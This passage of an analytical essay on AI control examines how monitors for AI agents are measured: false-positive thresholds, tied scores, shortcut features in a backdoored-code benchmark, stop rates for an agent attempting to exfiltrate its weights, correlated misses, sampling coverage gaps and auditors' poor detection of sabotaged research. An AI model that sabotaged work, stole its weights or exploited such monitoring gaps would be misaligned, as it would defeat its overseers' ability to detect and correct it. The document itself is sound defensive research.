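An upper bound like this is a poor estimate to use in further calculations. Using 3.75% as the false-positive rate, the company would expect about 3,750 false alarms a month and might reject a monitor that would have raised only 50. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that 95% bounds meant to be conservative can backfire in this way. They recommend using all the available information about the likely rate instead. The company can report the bound as a bound, but it should base its plans on a best estimate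 and a range.

The rule of three doesn't apply directly when the company chooses the threshold so that 1% of its sample scores at or above it. With 200 harmless runs, the threshold is the second-highest score. The true share of harmless runs that reach it could easily be anywhere from 0.1% to 2.8%, or about 120 to 2,800 flags a month. With 2,000 harmless runs, the range narrows to between 0.6% and 1.5%.

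The company will notice this mistake as soon as it applies the threshold to new traffic, because it will get far more or far fewer flags than it planned for. The mistake is also easy to fix, because the company has plenty of harmless runs. Test attacks are much scarcer. With about 30 examples of each kind of fraud, Srivastava and Paul put the margin of error on each catch rate at 19 percentage points. They would need 97 examples of each kind to reduce it to 10 points.

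Even a large sample can be unrepresentative. In the most ambitious test that Axelsson reviewed, detectors did much worse on unfamiliar attacks, but their false alarm rates did not rise correspondingly. He suspected this was because the organisers had varied the attacks but not the background traffic. In the running example, a threshold fitted in a quiet month could flag far too many runs once the security team starts its authorised break-in tests. The company should therefore check the threshold on traffic from a later period than the one used to set it.

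### Tied scores

A monitor that rates suspicion in whole numbers from 1 to 10 has at most ten useful thresholds. Suppose it rates 3% of harmless runs a 10. Even the strictest threshold then flags about 3,000 runs a month, so the company can't set one that fits its budget of 1,000 without flagging no runs at all.

Pramod and colleagues define the saturation floor as the share of harmless items that receive the top score, which is the smallest share of them a monitor can flag if it flags anything at all. In tests where a tool's output carries malicious instructions, the floor was 63% of harmless runs for one of their monitors and 86% for another. The first monitor had an AUROC of 0.96 on attacks spread over several user requests, so a monitor can have a usable threshold for one test and none for another.

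Srivastava and Paul had the same problem with a stricter threshold, above which their system would block a payment automatically. They wanted to block at most 1% of clean sessions, but too many clean sessions shared the top score. The only threshold that kept the rate strictly under 1% would have blocked nothing. They accepted a slightly higher rate, which reached 1.9% in one of three repetitions, and reported the actual rates.

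Another option is to choose at random among the tied items. In *Simple Features Beat Most AI Control Monitors*, Debsarkar and Nahata (2026) flag everything above the threshold, plus a random selection of the items exactly on it, so that the expected false-positive rate matches the target. In the running example, the company would audit 1,000 of the roughly 3,000 runs with a score of 10. Even if the monitor gave eight of the ten attacks that top score, the auditors would see fewer than three of them on average.

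Selecting randomly among the top-scoring runs doesn't fix a badly saturated monitor. If a monitor gives its top score to 63% of harmless runs, a 1% audit budget covers about one in 63 of the runs with that score. The company would catch at most 1.6% of attacks, compared with 1% if it ignored the monitor and audited at random.

Finer scores help more. Averaging five ratings from 1 to 10 gives 46 possible values instead of ten, though runs rated 10 all five times still tie. Some monitors, like those tested by Yang and colleagues, output only yes or no. They have no threshold to adjust, so each has a single false-positive rate and a single catch rate. If one flags more runs than the company can audit, the company has to choose among them at random or find another way to rank them.

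### Does the test measure sabotage detection?

Everything so far assumes that the test attacks differ from the harmless examples only in being attacks. Debsarkar and Nahata tested this assumption on a standard public dataset for monitors of AI-written code. Each item is a solution to a programming problem. Some solutions are honest, and the others contain a backdoor, so they pass the tests but give a wrong answer on some input the attacker chose. A monitor is supposed to score well only by finding the backdoor.

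The researchers trained a "bag-of-words" classifier, based only on how often words and pairs of words appear in a program. It reached an AUROC of 0.806 on the test items. In published results for 24 openly available language models acting as monitors, the median AUROC was 0.610, and the classifier beat 20 of the 24. However, it had the advantage of training on other items from the same dataset.

It could do this because people had written the honest programs and language models had written the backdoored ones, so the style of the code gave the answer away. To check this explanation, Debsarkar and Nahata had Claude Sonnet 5, a newer model, write programs of both kinds. They then retrained the classifier on each combination of authors, using the 99 problems for which Sonnet 5 had produced a backdoor that appeared to work:

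| Honest programs by | Backdoored programs by | AUROC of the bag-of-words classifier |
|---|---|---|
| People | Older models | 0.79 |
| People | Sonnet 5 | 0.95 |
| Sonnet 5 | Older models | 0.91 |
| Sonnet 5 | Sonnet 5 | 0.75 |

When Sonnet 5 wrote only one kind of program, the two kinds became much easier to tell apart. When it wrote both, the AUROC fell to slightly below the original figure. It stayed that high partly because Sonnet 5 tended to lay out its programs differently when the researchers asked for a backdoor. When a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote both kinds, the classifier's AUROC was 0.53, little better than chance. However, only two of Haiku's 611 attempted backdoors worked.

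Features of the problems also predicted which ones were backdoored. A second classifier used only each problem's difficulty, number of tests and description length, without any code. It had an AUROC of 0.766 and also beat 20 of the 24 monitors. The dataset labeled a problem as backdoored only if the backdoor worked, and backdoors are easier to hide when there are few tests. If the backdoor failed, the dataset used the human solution to that problem as an honest example.

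The bag-of-words classifier looks much weaker at a small audit budget. At a 2% false-positive rate, it caught 36% of the older models' backdoors that the researchers had verified, while Sonnet 5 as a monitor caught 78%. The comparison with the 24 published monitors uses AUROC, so it doesn't show how many of them the classifier would beat at that false-positive rate.

Of the 172 backdoors in the standard test set, 24 were not real. Seventeen worked only on inputs that the problem's rules exclude, and seven failed a public test. Removing these 24 hardly changed the AUROCs. The classifier's AUROC rose to 0.817, and those of the published monitors rose by 0.01 at the median.

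Invalid backdoors made a much bigger difference when Debsarkar and Nahata compared attackers. On the 54 problems where both backdoors were valid, the Sonnet 5 monitor caught 78% of the older models' backdoors and 61% of Sonnet 5's at a false-positive rate of 2%, a gap of 17 percentage points. When invalid backdoors were included, the catch rates appeared to be 77% and 37%, and the 40-point gap made Sonnet 5 look like a far better attacker. Of the 99 backdoors from each source, the checks rejected 14 by the older models and 40 by Sonnet 5.

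Sonnet 5's rejected backdoors had a median suspicion score of 5 out of 100, compared with 68 for its other backdoors. Before the check, each low score had counted as a missed attack. Using a smaller set of problems also contributed to the change.

The remaining gap is uncertain. Its 95% interval runs from almost zero to 32 points, and the threshold for a 2% false-positive rate depends on the two highest-scoring human programs out of 99. The gap is 19 points at a 1% false-positive rate and 8 points at 5%. Flagging only programs strictly above the threshold gives a gap of 20 points, and setting the threshold on Sonnet 5's honest programs instead of human ones gives 9. A threshold based on AI-written programs is probably the most relevant for a company whose harmless code comes from an AI system.

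Debsarkar and Nahata say they have not shown that monitors use these shortcuts. Their results for the Sonnet 5 monitor suggest that it mostly doesn't use them. When they replaced the honest human-written programs with honest ones by Sonnet 5, the monitor's AUROC barely changed, from 0.94 to 0.97. When they instead replaced the older models' backdoors with Sonnet 5's, it fell to 0.76, though some of those backdoors were invalid. They ran only two monitors themselves, neither trained on this dataset, and a monitor trained on it could learn the shortcuts. Their working backdoors came from one attacking model and one prompt, and Claude models wrote the programs that checked whether inputs were allowed.

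The study therefore casts more doubt on the dataset than on the monitors. A monitor that scores high on the dataset may be able to detect sabotage, but the score is only weak evidence that it can.

The company in the running example could easily make the same mistake. Its harmless runs come from everyday work and its test attacks from its security team, so the two may differ in length, choice of tools or type of task. Debsarkar and Nahata found that the number of characters alone helped to separate attacks from harmless runs in four of five sets of agent tasks, with an AUROC of up to 0.80, even though the same three models had produced both.

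They recommend publishing the results of such simple classifiers next to every monitor's score, swapping which source produces each kind of example, and verifying the attacks before comparing attackers. The company could train a classifier on word counts and run length and measure its catch rate at the same 1% false-positive rate. If this classifier caught four of ten test attacks, the monitor's five out of ten would be much less impressive. The company would then need a better test, in which the same model produces both the attacks and the harmless runs from the same prompt, and the choice of harmless runs doesn't depend on whether an attack succeeded.

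## From the catch rate to the probability of catastrophe

The catch rate at the audit budget is the share of attacks visible to the monitor that reach an auditor. An attack that reaches an auditor has not yet been stopped, so to estimate the probability of catastrophe, the company also needs to know how often the protocol stops an attack, how many successful attacks the harm requires, and what happens to the agent after a stop.

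### The stop rate

For the protocol to stop an attack, the attack has to occur in activity that the monitor sees and score above the threshold. An auditor then has to recognise it, and the response has to come before the harm. The stop rate s is the chance that all of this happens:

s = coverage × catch rate at the budget × audit accuracy × chance that the response comes in time

Suppose the company's monitor has an AUROC of 0.99, which in the textbook model gives a catch rate of 83% at a 1% budget. Suppose also that the monitor sees 90% of attacks, auditors recognise half of the attacks put before them, and the response comes in time for 80% of the attacks they recognise. Then s = 0.9 × 0.83 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.30, so the protocol stops about 30% of attacks even with an excellent monitor.

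| What has to happen | Chance, given everything above it | Attacks remaining out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor sees the activity | 0.90 | 9.0 |
| The attack scores above the threshold | 0.83 | 7.5 |
| The auditor recognises the attack | 0.50 | 3.7 |
| The response comes before the harm | 0.80 | 3.0 |

These values are illustrative assumptions. The formulas below are elementary probability applied to the running example, and the percentages they give are not measurements of any real protocol.

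The stop rate cannot exceed the smallest of the four factors. With these auditors, a perfect monitor would raise it only to 0.36, while keeping the same monitor and making the auditors perfect would raise it to 0.60. If the auditors recognised 90% of attacks, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.95 and a catch rate of 50% would give a stop rate of 0.32, slightly better than the monitor with an AUROC of 0.99 achieves with the weaker auditors.

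Multiplying the factors is exact as long as each one is calculated for the attacks that got through the earlier stages. Audit accuracy, for example, must be the accuracy on flagged attacks. Suppose half of all attacks are crude and half are subtle, the monitor flags all of the crude ones and 66% of the subtle ones, and auditors recognise 90% of crude attacks and 10% of subtle ones. A test on an even mix of attacks would put audit accuracy at 50%. But the flagged attacks are mostly crude, so auditors would recognise 58% of them, and a company using the 50% figure would underestimate its stop rate. If the auditors were strongest on the attacks that the monitor tends to miss, the company would overestimate it.

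Physical security has multiplied probabilities in a similar way for decades. *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems* (2007), teaching material from the International Training Course on guarding nuclear facilities, defines a site's effectiveness as the chance that guards interrupt an intruder multiplied by the chance that they defeat an intruder they have interrupted. *EASI* (Bennett, 1977) had earlier provided a way to calculate the chance of interruption on a hand-held programmable calculator, using detection, assessment, communications, delay and response time.

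In this tradition, an alarm counts only if it leaves enough time to act. If a theft takes 60 minutes and the guards need 20 minutes to arrive, an alarm in the last 20 minutes adds nothing to the site's effectiveness, however reliable the sensor is. The last factor in the stop rate accounts for the same timing requirement. A monitor that scores only finished runs can have a very high catch rate and still stop no attack that completes within a single run.

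The training course also requires both probabilities to come from the same attack scenario. It describes current practice as working out one attack plan in detail and simulating it. Some classroom exercises instead start from a simplified model of the intruder's path, a method the course calls "now-discredited". The company should be similarly cautious about the product of its own four inputs. The product shows which part of the protocol is weakest and gives a rough figure, but that figure is reliable only to the extent that the inputs describe the same attack scenario.

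The stop rate also depends on what counts as a stop. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested automatic checks that could approve an AI agent's proposed action, block it, or answer "review", which passes it to a human. One language model answered "review" for 47 of the 560 actions that it should have blocked. Counting "review" as a catch rather than a miss reversed five of the study's conclusions, each time in favour of the model that deferred to humans most. The study had no data on what human reviewers would have done. For the stop rate, a referral is therefore only a flag, and stopping the action still requires the audit and the response.

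### What the harm requires

Three cases show how the same stop rate can lead to very different catastrophe probabilities. In all three, we assume that the agent attacks and that any attack that isn't stopped succeeds.

In the simplest case, one success is enough, and the company withdraws the agent for good the first time it stops an attack. The first attack then decides everything. Either the weights leave the network, or the company stops the attack and there is no second one. The catastrophe probability is

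1 − s

With a stop rate of 0.30 this is 70%, however many attacks the agent would have made.

Now suppose the company only blocks the attack and lets the agent carry on working. If the agent makes n attempts, the weights stay inside only if the protocol stops every one of them. If it stops each attempt with probability s regardless of how the others went, it stops all of them with probability sⁿ. The catastrophe probability is therefore

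1 − sⁿ

Some harms take several successes. The company's network might limit how much data a single run can send out, so that the agent needs ten runs to move a full copy of the weights. If the company withdraws the agent as soon as it stops any of these transfers, the agent has to get all ten past the protocol. For a harm that needs k steps, with s now the chance of stopping a single step, the catastrophe probability is

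(1 − s)ᵏ

The table compares the three cases for a weak and a strong protocol, with ten attempts or ten steps. The last column gives the stop rate that would keep the probability of catastrophe at 10%.

| Case | Formula | s = 0.3 | s = 0.9 | Stop rate needed for 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One success is enough, a stop ends the deployment | 1 − s | 70% | 10% | 90% |
| One success is enough, a stop blocks only that attack | 1 − s¹⁰ | over 99.9% | 65% | 99% |
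| The harm needs ten steps, any stop ends the deployment | (1 − s)¹⁰ | 2.8% | one in ten billion | 21% |

### How the weaker protocol can be the safer one

Suppose a protocol stops nine attacks in ten but only blocks them, so the agent can try again. If the agent tries ten times and one success is enough for a catastrophe, the probability of catastrophe is 65%. That probability is only 2.8% under a protocol that stops three attacks in ten, if the agent needs ten successes and a single stop ends the deployment.

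The monitors behind these protocols could have very different detection metrics. The stop rate can't exceed the catch rate, so even with full coverage, flawless auditors and an instant response, a stop rate of 0.9 requires a catch rate of at least 90%. In the textbook model with a 1% budget, that requires an AUROC of about 0.995. Under the same conditions, an AUROC of 0.90 is enough for a stop rate of 0.3. Someone who saw only the two AUROCs would probably approve the wrong deployment.

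Within each row of the table, the higher stop rate is always safer, so neither result is an argument against having a good monitor. The reversal appears only between rows, because the rows differ in how many successes the harm requires and in what a stop achieves.

The same effect appears in two common measures of AI agents' ordinary usefulness. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* explains that pass@k is the chance that an agent succeeds at least once in k tries, while pass^k is the chance that it succeeds every time. An agent that succeeds 75% of the time passes three trials in a row only about 42% of the time. By ten tries, pass@k is close to 100% and pass^k is close to zero. If we count attacks instead of tasks, an agent whose attacks succeed 10% of the time has a pass@10 of 65%, and one whose steps succeed 70% of the time has a pass^10 of 2.8%.

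The company can choose to withdraw the agent after a confirmed attack, though it can't change how much damage one stolen copy can do. With a stop rate of 0.9 and ten attempts, withdrawal lowers the probability of catastrophe from 65% to 10%. Even an unreliable withdrawal policy helps a lot. If the company withdraws the agent after only half of the attacks it stops, each attack has a 10% chance of succeeding, a 45% chance of ending the deployment and a 45% chance of changing nothing. Over ten attempts, the probability that the agent succeeds before the company withdraws it is about 10/(10 + 45), or 18%.

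A limit on outgoing data also helps, because it can make a theft require ten successful transfers instead of one. But the low figure for ten steps holds only if one stop ends the plan. If the company just blocks each transfer it catches, the agent can try again, and its completed transfers still count. With a stop rate of 0.3 and twenty attempts, it has a 98% chance of completing at least ten transfers. A safety case that relies on the number of steps should therefore explain why one stop would end the plan.

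### When misses go together

The formulas for ten attempts and ten steps assume that the protocol has an independent chance of catching the attack each time. This is doubtful for the steps of a single plan, which tend to resemble each other. If the monitor doesn't flag the first transfer, it may well miss the next nine too.

Suppose the protocol always stops 30% of plans at the first step and never stops the other 70% at any step. A test that samples single steps would still measure a stop rate of 30%, but the probability of catastrophe is 70%, however many steps the harm takes.

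Less extreme differences between plans matter too. If the protocol stops each step of half the plans with probability 0.5 and each step of the other half with probability 0.1, the average is again 0.3. Over ten steps, the protocol stops nearly all the plans in the first group, but 35% of those in the second succeed. The probability of catastrophe is therefore 17%, six times the figure from the simple formula.

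Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, explain the mathematics for a related problem. Engineers sometimes have separate teams write two versions of a safety program, in the hope that both will rarely fail on the same input. The review describes a model by Eckhardt and Lee in which each input has a difficulty, the chance that a randomly chosen version fails on it. Even if the teams work entirely independently, the chance that both versions fail on a random input is

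(average difficulty)² + variance of the difficulty

In a small example with five possible inputs, a randomly chosen version fails with probability 0.0058. If two versions failed independently, both would fail with probability 0.0058², or about 0.0000336. The true probability is 0.0037, about 110 times higher. Assuming independence gives the right answer only if every input is equally difficult.

The same formula gives the chance that a protocol misses two steps of one plan. In the all-or-nothing example, the average miss rate is 0.7 and its variance is 0.21, so the chance of missing both steps is 0.49 + 0.21 = 0.70. Littlewood and colleagues explain that a failure by one version is evidence that the input is difficult, which makes a failure by the other more likely. Likewise, when one step gets past the protocol, the plan is more likely to be a kind the protocol handles badly.

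Experiments with software have repeatedly found correlated failures. Littlewood and colleagues describe a 1986 study by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million test cases and found far more simultaneous failures than independence would predict. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) reports a similar experiment with versions written by AI coding agents, which had 429 simultaneous failures in a million test cases where independence predicted about 115.

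Research on sequences of inputs is a closer comparison for the steps of one plan. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) describes how failures cluster when successive inputs drift into a region that a system handles badly and stay there. The paper is about ordinary software, but an agent that spends ten runs on one project gives its monitor a similar sequence of inputs.

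In the running example, coverage is the most likely source of such clustering. The stop rate of 0.30 includes a factor of 0.9 for coverage. The formula for ten steps holds if each transfer independently has a 10% chance of being uncovered. But 10% of plans might instead run entirely on machines that the monitor doesn't cover, and those plans would always succeed. For the other 90%, the chance of stopping each step is 0.83 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.33, so about 1.8% of them get through all ten steps. In total, about 12% of plans succeed instead of 2.8%, and adding more steps can't bring that below 10%.

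When the company only blocks attacks, dependence lowers the risk instead. Suppose the agent repeats the same kind of attack ten times, and the protocol always stops 90% of kinds and never stops the rest. The probability of catastrophe is then 10%, compared with 65% if the attempts are independent. Complete dependence turns both formulas into 1 − s. The strong protocol's probability of catastrophe is again 10% and the weak one's is 70%, so the reversal disappears. The reversal requires some independence between attempts and between steps, and the company would have to show how much there is.

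### Adding a second monitor

Correlated misses also limit what a company gains by combining safeguards. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives the example of ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time, in a system that is unsafe only if they all fail. The probability that the system is unsafe is one in ten billion if the failures are independent, but 10% if they are perfectly correlated, in which case nine of the techniques add nothing.

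Yang measured the miss rates of some real combinations of monitors. Two language models each missed 10.5% of the actions that they should have blocked. If their misses were independent, both would miss the same action 1.1% of the time, but this happened 5.2% of the time. Adding the second model therefore halved the misses instead of cutting them to about a tenth. Combining one of the models with a set of fixed text-matching rules worked better. The rules alone missed 13.4%, but the combination missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if the misses were independent.

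A natural explanation is that two language models share blind spots that text-matching rules don't have. Yang's data can't settle this, because some actions may be hard for any language model to judge. Such shared difficulty accounted for 32% to 62% of the link between the models' misses, depending on the method. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes the same problem mathematically for AI systems that write and check software. The probability that a flaw escapes is the chance that the builder makes it times the chance that the checker misses it, averaged over all situations. This average exceeds the product of the two separate averages whenever the same situations are hard for both.

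The near-independence of rules and models may not carry over to other work either. On an outside collection of actions, where every check missed most cases, the errors of a rule and a model paired together were only about halfway between fully dependent and independent. Nobody in the study was trying to get past the checks, so its figures measure ordinary overlap in errors and can't predict how the checks would perform against a determined attacker.

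Improving one component can also leave the combination no better. Yang added extra rules that lowered the rules' own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, counting "review" as a miss. When combined with any three of the four language models in the study, the extra rules caught nothing new. A company considering a second monitor should therefore measure how many attacks both monitors miss, at thresholds that keep their combined flags within the audit budget.

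### Which assumptions are cautious

The example cautiously assumes that every unstopped attack succeeds. If half of them failed, the 65% risk for ten blocked attempts would fall to 40%. Treating repeated attempts as independent is usually cautious too, because an agent gains little from repeating a kind of attack that has already failed.

If a harm takes several steps, assuming that the monitor's chances of catching each step are independent makes the deployment look safer than it is. Using an average stop rate has the same effect if the agent can choose how it attacks. The nuclear training course avoids the averaging problem by using the lowest effectiveness across all the paths an intruder could take. Assuming a constant stop rate also understates the risk if an agent that remains in use can learn from its blocked attempts.

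The assumption that a stop ends the deployment can also fail in a less obvious way. If the company withdraws the agent, retrains it and redeploys it, an agent that is still hostile gets another attempt. At a stop rate of 0.9, three such deployments raise the probability of catastrophe from 10% to 27%. The formula for blocked attacks applies again, with one attempt per deployment.

False alarms also make this assumption less plausible. If auditors wrongly identified an attack in one of every thousand harmless runs they examined, the company would withdraw an agent that had not attacked about once a month. It would soon look for a milder response, which would bring its risk closer to the value given by the highest-risk formula.

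Research on runtime monitors for perception systems, such as the cameras of a self-driving car, reports the loss of useful work alongside the danger. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, proposed measuring the hazard that a monitor removes, the hazard that remains and the useful work that the system loses. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, applied these measures to software that finds the runway in images taken during landing. The software made an error on 20.2% of the images. With three monitors, the share of images with an undetected error fell to 10.5%, but the monitors also rejected correct results on 31.1% of all images. The errors weren't deliberate, and each image counted separately, so the study didn't need a formula for repeated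 attempts.

### The chance that the system attacks at all

The figures so far assume an agent that attacks. To get the overall probability of catastrophe, each must be multiplied by p, the probability that the agent is one that attacks. If p is 5%, the 65% becomes 3.3% and the 2.8% becomes 0.14%. The ratio between the two deployments is the same for any p, so the value of p affects how worried the company should be but not which deployment is safer.

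The probability p applies to the agent as a whole, not to each run. The same model produces all 100,000 monthly runs, so if it is inclined to steal its weights in one run, it probably is in many others. A base rate of one attack in 10,000 runs could therefore mean that the agent is certain to make ten attacks a month, or that it has a 90% chance of never attacking and a 10% chance of attacking a hundred times a month. Suppose the company's only response is to block attacks, and it blocks 90% of them. The monthly probability of catastrophe is then 65% in the first case and 10% in the second. It is 10% in the second case because a hundred attempts are almost certain to include a success, so the probability of catastrophe is about the same as the probability that the agent attacks at all.

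## What happens after a flag: coverage, auditors and delay

The stop rate of 0.30 in the running example assumed 90% coverage, 50% audit accuracy and an 80% chance of a timely response, in addition to the catch rate. There is little published evidence on these three numbers, and much of it is less encouraging than the assumptions.

### How much the monitor sees

Scoring everything an agent does takes computing time, so a company may score only a sample. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) separates blocking measures, which can stop an action, from offline monitoring, which examines activity afterwards. According to the outside commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the offline monitors read every item in one category of internal traffic and 25%, 5%, 0.2% and 0.02% of the items in four others, though Anthropic applied the lowest rate inconsistently.

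The table shows what such rates mean for attacks that each consist of one item, if the sampling is random.

| Share of items sampled | Chance of seeing at least one attack in ten | Attacks needed for an even chance of seeing one |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 1 |
| 25% | 94% | 3 |
| 5% | 40% | 14 |
| 0.2% | 2% | 347 |
| 0.02% | 0.2% | 3,466 |

A low sampling rate can still reveal repeated misbehavior. If a model misbehaves in thousands of items a month, a 0.2% sample will contain a few of them, and the company can then look for more. But if one successful attempt is enough to cause a catastrophe, the stop rate can't exceed the sampling rate. According to the commentary, the cybersecurity incidents that led Anthropic to raise its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" all occurred in traffic sampled at 0.2%.

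The sampled items are single model outputs or tool calls, so a monitor has several chances to see part of a long run. If the company sampled each of a run's 50 steps independently at 5%, it would see at least one step 92% of the time. Some of Anthropic's monitors also read the prompt, which at each step of an agent's run usually contains the record so far. This probably helps explain why roughly half of the tokens from its agent software reach such a monitor at some point, even though the sampling rates are mostly far lower. A monitor can still see part of a run and miss the harmful step, so reports of coverage need to specify whether they count runs, steps or tokens.

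Coverage is also a share of attacks, which may not be spread evenly over the traffic. Suppose the company in the running example scores all of 60,000 runs, a quarter of another 30,000 and 0.2% of the last 10,000. It scores about 67,500 of the 100,000 runs, so it could truthfully report that it monitors 68% of its traffic. If the attack that matters requires access to the model's weights, and only the machines handling the last 10,000 runs have that access, coverage of that attack is 0.2%.

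To measure coverage, the company needs a count of the agent's activity that doesn't come from the monitor. Computing bills could provide one, since unlogged runs still use processors. The company can compare this count with the monitor's for each place where the agent works, giving most weight to the places from which the agent could cause the defined harm.

Without such a count, the company may learn of a gap only from the damage. The commentary describes an agent outside Anthropic's automated monitoring that deleted a large number of jobs on a computing cluster. Anthropic discovered the gap because of the deletion. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but there is no monitoring record to check this against, which makes it harder to tell whether the deletion was an attack or a mistake.

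In late August, Anthropic reported that it had since expanded offline monitoring to cover most other forms of internal work by agents based on its most advanced models. The wider coverage is an improvement, but nobody can include it in a stop rate without a number for the share of work covered.

### Eleven months without a flag

A safeguard that is supposed to cover everything may not run on some traffic. Anthropic uses classifiers to block requests for help with biological weapons. From May 2025 to April 2026, those classifiers did not run on any traffic from the platforms where contractors rate its models' answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that this affected roughly 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges.

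Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* explains that the same setting had also switched off the logging of flags, so exchanges that should have raised a flag left no record of one and reached no reviewer. Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 review the stored exchanges, and it flagged 1,197. Anthropic's own staff had produced 757 of these, and another 378 came from deliberate tests of the safeguards. People read the remaining 62 and a sample of 30 tests. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses.

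The classifiers were there to stop people misusing a model, not to stop an AI system attacking its developer, but a monitor for AI control could fail in the same way. The stop rate on these platforms was zero for the eleven months, yet the classifiers' measured catch rate would not have changed, because testing a classifier doesn't show whether it is connected to the traffic.

Nearly every monitor raises some false alarms, so a long period without flags should be suspicious. This kind of failure can last so long because an absence of flags looks like good news. The 62 exchanges that didn't come from the company's staff or tests average between five and six a month. If flags arrived independently at that rate, the probability of a month without any would be about 0.4%. This is only a rough guide, because the blocking classifiers may flag less than Sonnet 5 did and real flags tend to come in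 clusters. Still, a company that counted flags separately for each platform would have had a good chance of noticing the failure within a few months.

A more direct check is to send a harmless test item, designed to trigger the monitor, through every channel each week and see whether a person receives the alert. This tests the connection to the traffic, the logging and the alerting together. According to Clubic, Anthropic concluded that the discovery makes it more likely that there are other problems of this kind that it doesn't yet know about.

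### Whether auditors recognise an attack

*Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on audit accuracy, which it tested on whole research projects.

The study used ten new research questions about AI safety, such as whether a model can learn to predict how further training will change another model's behaviour. One researcher played a hostile AI system. The researcher first did each project honestly, then redid nine of them, aiming to reach a wrong main conclusion without getting caught. Three of those nine got two sabotaged versions each, which made 22 records in total, ten honest and twelve sabotaged.

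The 25 auditors had varying experience in machine learning and AI safety. They carried out 104 audits, three to six per record, and could spend up to 90 minutes of active work per audit. They had the final report, the code and results, a log of file changes and commands, and in most cases two audits written by Claude Opus 4.8. They could use other AI assistants and run experiments with no limit on computing power. Each auditor gave a probability that the project was sabotaged and up to five guesses about how.

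The auditors' probabilities barely separated sabotaged records from honest ones, with medians of 54% and 40%. Their AUROC was 0.59, with a 95% interval from 0.37 to 0.77, so the auditors may have done no better than chance. A threshold of 54% caught 51% of the sabotaged records and misclassified 31% of the honest ones as sabotage. Lowering the threshold to 30% raised those figures to 82% and 73%. The AUROC rose from 0.51 after 30 minutes to 0.56 after an hour, so more time may have helped a little, but that improvement could also be due to chance.

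The 51% catch rate is close to the 50% audit accuracy assumed in the running example, but auditors with these error rates would also wrongly accuse 31% of harmless runs. If a monitor sent the company's auditors five attacks and 995 harmless runs a month, they would recognise two or three of the attacks and wrongly accuse about 308 harmless runs. Only 0.8% of their accusations would be correct, compared with 0.5% of the monitor's flags before auditing, so the company couldn't withdraw its agent on the basis of an accusation.

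Audit accuracy should therefore be reported with a false-positive rate, just as a monitor's catch rate should. If the company can tolerate a wrong accusation in 1% of the harmless runs it audits, that is already about ten a month. At that rate, under the equal-spread model, auditors with an AUROC of 0.59 would recognise only about 2% of attacks. With the other assumptions unchanged, the stop rate would fall from 0.30 to about 0.01. This estimate is rough, because the sample is far too small to measure accuracy at a 1% false-positive rate directly.

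### Finding what is wrong

For some harms, suspicion is enough to justify acting. A company that suspects an agent of copying its weights can cut the connection first and investigate later. But someone who wants to use research that may have been sabotaged has to know which part is wrong.

The saboteur planted 33 flaws. Shenoy and colleagues class 17 of them as major, meaning that the main conclusion would stay badly distorted unless someone fixed them. Across the audits, auditors had 155 opportunities to identify a flaw. They fully identified it in 27 cases (17%), partly identified it in 14 and missed it in 114. Sixteen of the 33 flaws were not even partly identified by any auditor.

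Auditors could also find one flaw and miss the others. In one record, the learning rate, which controls how fast a model changes in training, was set much too low. Four of the five auditors fully identified this flaw and the fifth partly identified it, but none found the other two major flaws in the same project. A team that corrected only the learning rate would still have been relying on sabotaged research.

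The 17% may overstate the auditors' success, because a correct guess counted even if the auditor gave it a low probability and listed it among several wrong ones. So an auditor can name the right flaw and still leave the team unsure what to fix.

Different auditors found different flaws, so combining several audits of one record gave better results than using a single audit. With half credit for partial answers, a single human audit scored 21.9% on average. Taking the better answer for each flaw from two audits raised the score to 33.9%, and taking the best from all three to six audits raised it to 47.0%. These gains assume that someone can pick the right answer from among the audits.

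But with a fixed audit budget, auditing one run again leaves another run unaudited. Suppose the company has the monitor with an AUROC of 0.95, and its auditors' scores can stand in for audit accuracy. If it audits 1,000 runs once, the monitor flags 50% of attacks and the auditors recognise 21.9% of those, so about 11% of all attacks are both flagged and recognised. If it audits 500 runs twice, the monitor flags only 40% of attacks, but the auditors recognise 33.9% of those, which raises the total to about 14%. Auditing 200 runs about five times each also gives about 14%. So when auditors are weak, the company may do better to examine fewer runs more thoroughly, at least up to a point.

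### AI auditors

The best AI models did at least as well as the human auditors. Shenoy and colleagues had nine models audit every record twice, once with each of two procedures. Claude Fable 5.1 fully identified 31.8% of the flaws in an average audit, GPT-5.6 Sol 27.3% and GPT-6 Astra 25.8%, compared with 17.4% for the human auditors. Astra's AUROC was 0.74 and Fable 5.1's was 0.73.

These three models' advantage over the human auditors is likely but not certain. When the researchers resampled the ten experiments, the models beat the auditors on identification, with half credit for partial answers, in 94% to 97% of the samples, and on AUROC in 73% to 95%. The 95% intervals for the differences all include zero.

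The conditions mostly favoured the human auditors, who could run experiments, read AI audits and learn the right answer after each record, but their AI assistants were older than Astra and Fable 5.1. The comparison is between two whole ways of auditing, and it doesn't show what people could do with help from the newest models.

Adding AI auditors is also much easier than adding human ones. With two audits per record, Astra and Fable 5.1 each identified 17 of the 33 flaws at least in part, as many as all the human audits together. Yet an AUROC of 0.74 would still imply recognising only about 8% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 1%. Across all the human and AI reports, 13 flaws were never fully identified, five of them major. A company that uses a strong model as an auditor also needs a reason to trust it, just as it did when choosing a monitor.

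### How far the audit results carry over

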